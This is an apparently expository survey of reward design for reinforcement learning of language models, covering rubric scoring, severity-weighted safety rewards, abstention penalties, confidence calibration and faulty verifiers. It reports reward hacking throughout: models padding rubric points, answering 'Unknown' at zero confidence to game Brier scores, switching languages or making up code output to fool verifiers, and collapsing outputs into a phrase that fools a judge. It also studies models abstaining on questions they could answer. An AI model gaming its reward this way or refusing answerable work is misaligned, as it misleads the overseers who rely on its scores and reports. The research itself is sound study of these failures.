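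Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted almost 13,000 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% penalises faults. During training on medical questions, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

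The resulting answers were longer and worse. Three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. This run used an accurate judge; in a run with a cheaper one, the share of newly credited points that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training.

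*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up points, which lets a response make up for a missed emergency with easy advice about rest and fluids. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion mentioned it.

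Training followed these incentives. The researchers scored a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers for coverage, using the HealthBench rubrics, and for appropriateness, using doctors' separate criteria for whether an answer made the right decision for the patient.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

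The last row is the researchers' own method, ProRubric. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains. ProRubric recovered over a third of the lost appropriateness but left the model well below where it began. This may be partly because points are still added across groups, so points from one group can make up for those lost in another.

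In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed pitfall cancels all credit for the answer and the rubric. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, scores each dimension of a response from −1 to 1 and assigns a penalty score if the agent breaks a strict rule. Such vetoes stop a model from making up for a serious error with points earned elsewhere, but they also remove gradation, since one serious error is then penalised as much as three. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead adjusts the wording and points of the criteria during training.

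### Safety rewards weighted by severity

OpenAI has used a severity scale in training one of its main products. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that went into GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. The newer method grades the response itself, with two reward models. One scores its helpfulness h and the other its safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

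r = h · s

The score s is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's content policy, intermediate for a minor violation and 0 for a severe one. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. The invented scores below show how the product of s and helpfulness behaves.

| Response to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
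| Detailed answer, minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| General advice, no violation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The reward never goes below zero, so once an answer scores zero, making it more harmful doesn't lower the reward. Instructions for a dangerous firework and for a biological weapon could both score 0, only slightly less than a bare refusal. The product also lets helpfulness outweigh a minor violation, as in the second row. A model could learn to add forbidden detail until the drop in its safety score outweighs the gain in helpfulness.

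Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on refusals and one on the new reward. Human reviewers then rated both models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The new reward reduced the share of clearly unsafe responses by 33%. GPT-5 produced 50% fewer clearly unsafe responses than the earlier model o3, although those two differ in many other ways. Among unsafe responses to questions related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

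The company that writes the content policy sets this severity scale, and two models must score each response. The evaluation did not compare the scale with a plain safe-or-unsafe score, so part of the improvement may come from rewarding helpful alternatives to refusal.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward altogether. It gives each response a reward r and a separate cost c, and maximises the average reward subject to a limit d on the average cost. A common approach turns this into a single objective:

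E[r] − λ · (E[c] − d)

The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of harm lowers the model's reward. The algorithm raises λ while average harm exceeds a limit chosen by the designer, and lowers it, though never below zero, while harm is within that limit. Suppose recommending an overdose counts as 1 unit of harm and the limit is 0.01. A model that recommends overdoses 20% of the time is far over the limit, so λ keeps rising until overdoses become rare enough. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) applied this idea to language models.

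The designer still has to choose the size of each cost. If a near miss has a cost of 0.01 and an overdose has a cost of 1, a hundred near misses use up as much of the limit as one overdose. A limit on the average cost also allows severe errors if they are rare enough. GRPO can also cancel the effect of the multiplier λ. If it subtracts λc from the reward before rescaling, a group with only right doses and overdoses gets the same advantages for any λ. Rescaling the rewards and costs separately, then multiplying the rescaled costs by λ, would avoid this.

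### Written feedback

A failed program usually produces an error message, which says far more than a reward of 0. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn such messages into corrections for individual tokens. The model first answers as usual. The algorithm then puts the feedback into the prompt and asks the same model how probable each token of its original answer now seems. Writing f for the feedback, the advantage of token yₜ is

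Aₜ = log [ π(yₜ | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Suppose the model writes 500 mg digit by digit and gets feedback that the dose exceeds the safe maximum of 60 mg. If this feedback lowers the probability of the second zero from 0.4 to 0.02, that token gets an advantage of −3.0. If it raises the probability of the first digit, which was right, from 0.90 to 0.95, that digit gets +0.05. The penalty falls almost entirely on the extra zero. The method, called SDPO, makes the same comparison for tokens the model could have written instead, so it also indicates what to write.

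On 131 recent contest problems from the programming test LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version of SDPO that averaged the advantages over each response, so that all its tokens received the same value, as they do in GRPO. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, which suggests that the extra information helps and that applying it token by token helps further.

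After 60 training steps, the model scored 48.3% when its feedback included both error messages and a correct solution from the same group. It scored 42.6% with only the correct solution and 39.9% with only the error messages.

Grading takes little compute here, because the model only has to re-score text it has already written. But the model must be able to interpret the feedback. SDPO's advantage over GRPO was small for small models, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training can also become unstable, because the model being trained is its own teacher. When the teacher changed as fast as the student, training eventually diverged, but slowing the teacher's changes fixed this.

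In SDPO, a token's penalty depends on how much the feedback changes the probability the model gives it, not on how much harm the token would do. The wrong digits in 55 mg and 500 mg may therefore receive equal penalties, even if the feedback describes the first dose as slightly too high and the second as fatal.

The kind of feedback also matters. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) compared two kinds, comments on each step of a solution and a complete reference solution. The comments led to large negative advantages at the wrong steps and left the right ones alone. The reference solution lowered the probability of even fully correct answers, because the teacher also penalised differences in style. Rubrics may also be poor feedback. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave the teacher the rubric for each prompt, and the average score over seven benchmarks fell from 39.2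 to 36.6 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 44.0 to 37.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Those runs generated less text than the reinforcement learning runs, so the comparison with other methods is not entirely fair.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model instead writes a second answer after reading a critique of its first, and training teaches it to give the improved answer straight away. This requires generating another response, but it lets the model change its whole approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that correcting the original answer token by token can miss early mistakes. If a dose calculation starts from the wrong formula, each later line may look reasonable given the one before, so the corrections need to account for how early choices affect the rest of the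 answer.

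## Penalising wrong answers more than admitted ignorance

Penalising an answer of 500 mg more than one of 55 mg does not necessarily give a model a reason to say "I don't know". If a verifier gives 1 for the right dose and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" scores the same as an overdose, while any guess has some chance of scoring 1.

### Why guessing pays

Let q be the chance that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, answering scores q on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever q is above zero. OpenAI illustrates this with a question about someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance.

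Training with these scores can eliminate abstention. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with rewards of 1 and 0. Before training, the model answered 39% of questions correctly and 55% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 6%. Afterwards it answered 56% correctly and 44% incorrectly, and never abstained.

The usual remedy is to deduct L points for a wrong answer and keep 0 for an abstention. The average score for answering is then

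q − L · (1 − q) = (1 + L) · q − L

which is positive only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows this threshold for four penalties, with the average score for answering at three levels of q.

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Score at q = 0.4 | Score at q = 0.8 | Score at q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
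| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

In the dose example, the model gives 50 mg a probability of 0.4. If that is also the real chance that 50 mg is correct, the model should answer when the penalty for wrong answers is zero and abstain under the other three penalties. A model that overestimates its chances of being right will still answer too often.

Some standardised tests have long deducted marks for wrong answers. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a mark makes a blind guess worth zero on average, because 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0. A candidate who can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing among the other four. With this deduction, answering raises the expected score whenever the candidate is more than 20% confident, and a clinician would want a much higher threshold.

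The penalty can be set higher for questions where more is at stake, for example 9 for a question about a heart drug and 1 for a question about a vitamin. Within one question, however, wrong answers of 55 mg and 500 mg receive the same penalty.

### Telling a model about the penalty

Most benchmarks deduct nothing for wrong answers. OpenAI looked at ten widely used ones and found that nearly all gave no credit for "I don't know". Its figures for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. The last four rows give the scores per 100 questions, calculated from those figures with the formula above.

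| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with L = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score with L = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with L = 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Score with L = 9 | −212 | −651 |

The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate, but it scores lower than the newer model with any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.04. With a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score higher than either.

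Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which each benchmark question comes with its scoring rule. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and be more cautious when each error loses nine points. They want these rubrics in the main benchmarks, because a few separate tests for false statements would have little influence while hundreds of others reward guessing.

An open rubric only works if models respond to it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models of the time on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. Their prompts let the models abstain, set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and told them to maximise their expected score. To do so, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%, 83%, 96% or 99% respectively.

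The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Raising the penalty hardly changed how often they abstained. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, a model that gets 10% of answers wrong averages about −9 points per question, while one that always abstains scores zero.

A model that was wrongly certain of every answer would behave the same way. But Mohamadi and colleagues report that models sometimes reasoned about their uncertainty and acknowledged the penalty, then answered anyway. They conclude that models need to learn during training when to abstain. OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini show that a model can abstain often.

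### Training with three rewards

Mohamadi and colleagues next put the penalty into the training reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They used Dr. GRPO, which preserves the size of the penalty. They first tested this on logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie.

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 each reduced wrong answers to less than 2%. The models trained with these penalties abstained on about 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart.

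The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder problems in the MATH benchmark. The scores in the last two columns are calculated from their results, again per 100 questions.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with L = 1 | Score with L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | almost 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

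A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but also 25 points of right ones, so about 88% of the answers the model gave up would have been right. Giving them up still made sense, because with a penalty of 10 an answer is worth giving only if it is at least 91% likely to be right.

An abstention can also trigger another attempt. On the logic puzzles, retrying whenever the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. A system could instead pass the question to a less cautious model or to a person.

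### Collapse into constant abstention

With a penalty of 20, the puzzle-solving model abstained on every question. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. Presumably the few answers it still gave were right often enough to make answering worthwhile again.

Gao and colleagues found the same collapse with a penalty of only 1 and traced it to how GRPO compares answers within a group. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces abstention on every question the model cannot yet answer, including those it could have learned to answer.

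When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on batches of 64, it quickly reached 100% abstention. Once every response is an abstention, all advantages are zero, so training cannot reverse the collapse. Larger batches reduced the early loss of accuracy.

A weak model can also do nearly as well as possible by always abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining, *a*. A model with probability *q* of being right earns 2*q* − 1 on average by answering, which is more than it earns by abstaining only when *q* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. The table gives their results on multiple-choice medical questions as shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

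| Reward for abstaining | Answer only above | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 answered 68%. When abstaining earned 0.3, Granite's initial accuracy was well below the 65% threshold, and the model stopped answering. It could have earned slightly more reward by answering some questions. When abstaining earned 0, it still answered 21% of them and got 71% of those right, which is above the 65% threshold. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

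Gao and colleagues prevent the collapse by making the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group. An abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any response in the group is right, and +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half the questions use plain rewards of 1 and 0, so that the model learns to answer what it can before it learns to abstain.

The next table compares results for Llama 3.1 8B on the same factual questions. The scores in the last two columns are calculated from the first three.

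| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with L = 1 | Score with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −17 | −127 |
| Rewards of 1 and 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 13 | −75 |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23 | 0 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26 | −7 |

KARL gave more right answers than the fixed three-level reward but also more wrong ones. It scores higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one. One reason for the extra wrong answers may be that KARL penalises abstaining when any attempt in the group is right, even by luck. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer.

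The opposite failure occurs when a model abstains too rarely during training to learn to do it. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning and not at all afterwards. When Gao and colleagues used only rewards of 1 and 0 in the first stage, their model also stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

Jha and colleagues tried to solve this by first fine-tuning Granite on data in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the answers at random. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Without the extra fine-tuning, it got 66% right and 34% wrong. The fine-tuned model would score higher only if a wrong answer lost nearly four times as many points as a right answer earned.

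### Penalties for needless abstention

Some questions have no definite answer because the user has left something out. A clinician might ask for "the usual dose" without naming the drug. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared five models' answers to complete questions with their answers to versions of the same questions that had unclear references. The models asked for clarification in about a third of the incomplete cases and guessed in the rest. Their guesses were wrong more often than their answers to the complete questions, and the wording gave almost no sign of which answers to distrust.

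Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise missing information. One of their examples asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. About 30% of the training questions lacked information needed to answer them, and the training data marked which ones. On these, the model scored 0.3 for abstaining and 1 if it also explained correctly what was missing. On answerable questions, it scored 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". Correct formatting added 1 on both kinds of question.

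| Penalty for needless abstention | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without the penalty, the model declined to answer more than a third of the answerable questions. A penalty of 1 brought this rate close to its original level, and the model still abstained on most unanswerable questions. A model trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten points more, but abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

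This scheme scores "I don't know" below a wrong answer on answerable questions, the reverse of a three-level reward. It suits a model that should notice when a question is incomplete, but it would not teach a model to admit that it has never learned the dose of a particular drug, since that question has an answer.

### Rewards for stated confidence

An abstention does not show how unsure the model is. The model could instead always answer and give its confidence c, between 0 and 1, and the reader could decide whether c is high enough. The grader then has to reward the model for giving its true chance of being right.

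One way to do this uses the Brier score, (c − o)², where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score acts as a penalty, so lower is better. If the answer is right with probability q, the average penalty is

q · (1 − c)² + (1 − q) · c² = (c − q)² + q · (1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when c equals q. Overstating and understating confidence by the same amount raise the average penalty equally.

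The log score is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its average is also lowest when c equals q, but it penalises confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 has a Brier penalty of 0.81 and a log penalty of 2.3. At a confidence of 0.99 the penalties are 0.98 and 4.6, and as confidence approaches 1 the log penalty grows without limit. Both scores grade errors by the model's confidence and not by their size, so wrong answers of 55 mg and 500 mg get the same penalty if the model is equally confident in them.

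Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness:

r = o − (c − o)²

The RLCR method gives a right answer a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c², where c is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1. Researchers used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

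To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. They also tested the models on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewards of 1 and 0 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
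| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little change in accuracy. On the other datasets, it roughly halved the untrained model's calibration error, while training with rewards of 1 and 0 slightly increased it.

Stated confidence can have a low calibration error without being useful. A model with 62% accuracy could reach an error of zero by stating 62% confidence for every answer. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer were picked at random, the RLCR-trained model had given the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

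### How a wrong answer can earn a perfect score

If a grader used only the Brier score, a model could earn a perfect score without learning anything about medicine. It could answer every dose question with "purple" and state a confidence of 0%. Each answer would be wrong, matching the stated confidence, so the penalty would be zero. An honest attempt with an 80% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 80% would have an average penalty of 0.16.

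Adding a large enough reward for correctness removes this incentive. The table gives the average reward for a model that states its confidence accurately.

| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and twice Brier | Correctness and log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
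| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With RLCR's reward, the average is q − q(1 − q) = q², where q is the chance of being right, so it always rises with q. If the Brier penalty counts double, an answer certain to be wrong scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the attempt's chance of success is below 50%. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models do learn this trick. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets. When the reward was the Brier score or the log score alone, the model's accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four. In some runs with poorly designed rewards, the model gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

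Adding too small a correctness reward produced a less obvious failure. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

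As the theory predicts, the model gave up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but made hardly any difference on another.

Tan and colleagues derived a simple test for such rewards. It applies when stating the true confidence is optimal and higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. A reward passes if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at a confidence close to zero. RLCR's reward passes because both earn 0 there. Doubling the Brier penalty makes it fail because the right answer then earns −1, and the log score fails because it gives the right answer an unlimited penalty. A developer can still use the log score by giving it less weight and excluding confidence values very close to 0 or 1.

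Passing this test does not guarantee good results. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards passes it but has no limit on the penalty for a confident error. On the first mathematics dataset, the model trained with this reward got 33% of the easy problems right, compared with 53% for the model trained on correctness alone. The two models had similar results on the other three datasets.

### Adjustable confidence targets

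The Brier reward and the deduction of L points are more closely related than they look. Suppose a grader sets a threshold t and gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is the earlier rule on a different scale, with L = t/(1 − t). A model with a stated confidence of c would answer for every threshold below c. Adding up its scores over all those thresholds and doubling the total gives

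2 · (c − c²/2) = 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −2 · c²/2 = −c² for a wrong one

RLCR uses exactly these rewards. It in effect trains a model for every threshold at once, while a three-level reward trains it for only one.

A third option is to state the threshold in the prompt and train one model to follow it. This would make open rubrics work as intended, but early attempts failed. Mohamadi and colleagues found that such a model responded only weakly to the stated penalty, and another group found no response.

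In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and two universities identified two problems with penalising wrong answers according to a confidence target. First, GRPO's rescaling cancels the size of the penalty when a group of answers contains only two of the three possible outcomes (correct, wrong or "I don't know"), and groups with all three were rare. Second, without the rescaling, questions with high targets dominate the updates and make training unstable, because the penalty rises from 1 at a target of 50% to 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

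The RLEC method drops the division by the standard deviation and multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ. This scaling does not change how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. The exponent b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so at a target of 90%, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. The large early penalties teach the model to distinguish targets, and the smaller later ones keep training stable. The model did not learn to distinguish targets when b was fixed at 1, and its abstention rate fluctuated sharply when b was fixed at 0.

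A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLEC abstained on about 19% of questions when the prompt set a target of 10%, and on 49% when the target was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks, but still fell short of the highest target. On competition mathematics, the model generally met its targets and responded to differences of one percentage point, whereas a model trained with RLCR gave its confidence only in steps of ten points.

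He and colleagues also scored 30-billion-parameter models with the rule above and averaged the scores over targets from 0 to 90%. The table includes two benchmarks of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified. For RLCR, the researchers counted an answer as an abstention if its stated confidence was below the target.

| Training | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA Verified | All questions from eight benchmarks |
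|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 1 and 0 | −0.198 | −0.309 | 0.195 |
| RLCR | −0.173 | −0.311 | 0.236 |
| RLEC | −0.015 | −0.132 | 0.261 |

RLEC had the best score in each column, and when the target was 0 it answered about as accurately as the model trained with rewards of 1 and 0. But at 4 billion parameters, RLCR scored higher overall than RLEC, 0.235 against 0.214.

On both tests of factual knowledge, every model in the table scored below zero, which is the score for always abstaining. On SimpleQA Verified, the RLEC model's answers fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. The model was trained on mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs to read, so it had little practice judging whether it could recall an obscure fact.

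## Penalties when the grader makes mistakes

If the correct dose is 50 mg, a verifier that compares text would reject 0.05 g, even though the two are equal. Rejecting a right answer like this is called a false negative. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, as when a language model acting as judge accepts 500 mg because the argument for it is convincing.

| Verifier's mistake | Training on right answers only | Training with penalties |
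|---|---|---|
| Rejects a right answer | Loses a good example | Pushes the right answer down |
| Accepts a wrong answer | Reinforces the wrong answer | Reinforces the wrong answer |

If seven responses in a group of eight give "50 mg" and one gives "0.05 g", this verifier rejects the last and GRPO assigns it an advantage of −2.65. With a correct verifier, the group would produce no update.

As a model improves, a larger share of its penalties falls on right answers. Suppose a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 10% of right ones. When the model is right half the time, 9% of the rejected responses are right. When it is right 95% of the time, that share rises to 66%.

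### Random errors

Let a be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a right one. If nothing else about the response affects these chances, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. With r as the true reward of 1 or 0, the average observed reward is

a + (1 − a − b) · r

The constant a cancels out of the expected update, like any other constant added to every reward. The expected update therefore keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b.

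In the dose example, a perfect verifier changes the four logits by +0.24, −0.12, −0.08 and −0.04 on average. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 for 50 mg and 0.1 for every other answer, so the overall average is 0.38. The logit of 50 mg then rises by 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.38), or 0.168, and the others fall by 0.084, 0.056 and 0.028. Each change is 0.7 times its size with the perfect verifier. The noise does not shrink with the changes, so the algorithm needs roughly twice as many responses (1/0.7²) for an equally reliable update.

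Suppose we add the share of right answers that the grader rejects to the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the sum is 1, the model learns nothing, and if it is more than 1, the model learns to give wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found this boundary in experiments on programming tasks. Its theory predicts that when the sum is below 1, random errors mainly slow learning down.

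Experiments support this only in part. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe a test by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though the factor was then 0.4 rather than 0.2. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that when two small Qwen models were trained with artificial errors, sampling many more responses per prompt did not close the gap in accuracy.

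Some algorithms subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point, and this is one cause of a lasting gap in accuracy. Verifier errors weaken the learning signal but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy.

### Systematic errors

A verifier that always rejects right answers in a particular format changes the direction of the update. Suppose the model writes the right dose as "50 mg" with probability 0.3 and as "0.05 g" with probability 0.1. A verifier that rejects every "0.05 g" rejects a quarter of the right answers. The table compares this with rejecting a quarter of them at random.

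| Response | Probability | Correct verifier | Random rejections | Always rejects "0.05 g" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 0.3 | +0.180 | +0.135 | +0.210 |
| 0.05 g | 0.1 | +0.060 | +0.045 | −0.030 |
| 55 mg | 0.3 | −0.120 | −0.090 | −0.090 |
| 500 mg | 0.2 | −0.080 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | −0.040 | −0.030 | −0.030 |

The wrong answers lose the same amount either way, but systematically rejecting "0.05 g" also trains the model to stop writing it. When the responses are freshly sampled from the current model, training on accepted answers alone has the same average effect, because making "50 mg" more likely makes every other answer less likely. When the responses are old, penalties do more damage, since they keep pushing "0.05 g" down after the model has almost stopped writing it.

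A verifier that wrongly rejects answers in one format does little harm if the model can switch to another. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately faulty verifiers. Rejecting right answers in a common format slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. Even rejecting every answer in English only caused a longer delay. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

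False positives did more lasting damage. In one test, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to use "python", the model wrote code and then made up the output.

Another faulty verifier accepted near misses, such as 55 mg when the right answer was 50 mg. By about step 50 it accepted almost every response, so the rewards no longer differed and learning stalled. Accepting near misses only above or only below the right answer reduced the verifier's initial error rate but made the final results worse, probably because it pushed the model to over- or underestimate. Partial credit would avoid the stall, since an exact answer would still earn more than a near miss.

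### Measured error rates

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes these measurements:

| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model on altered solutions | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The last column does not show whether a model can learn to exploit the grader's errors. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that could be fooled by stock opening phrases, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

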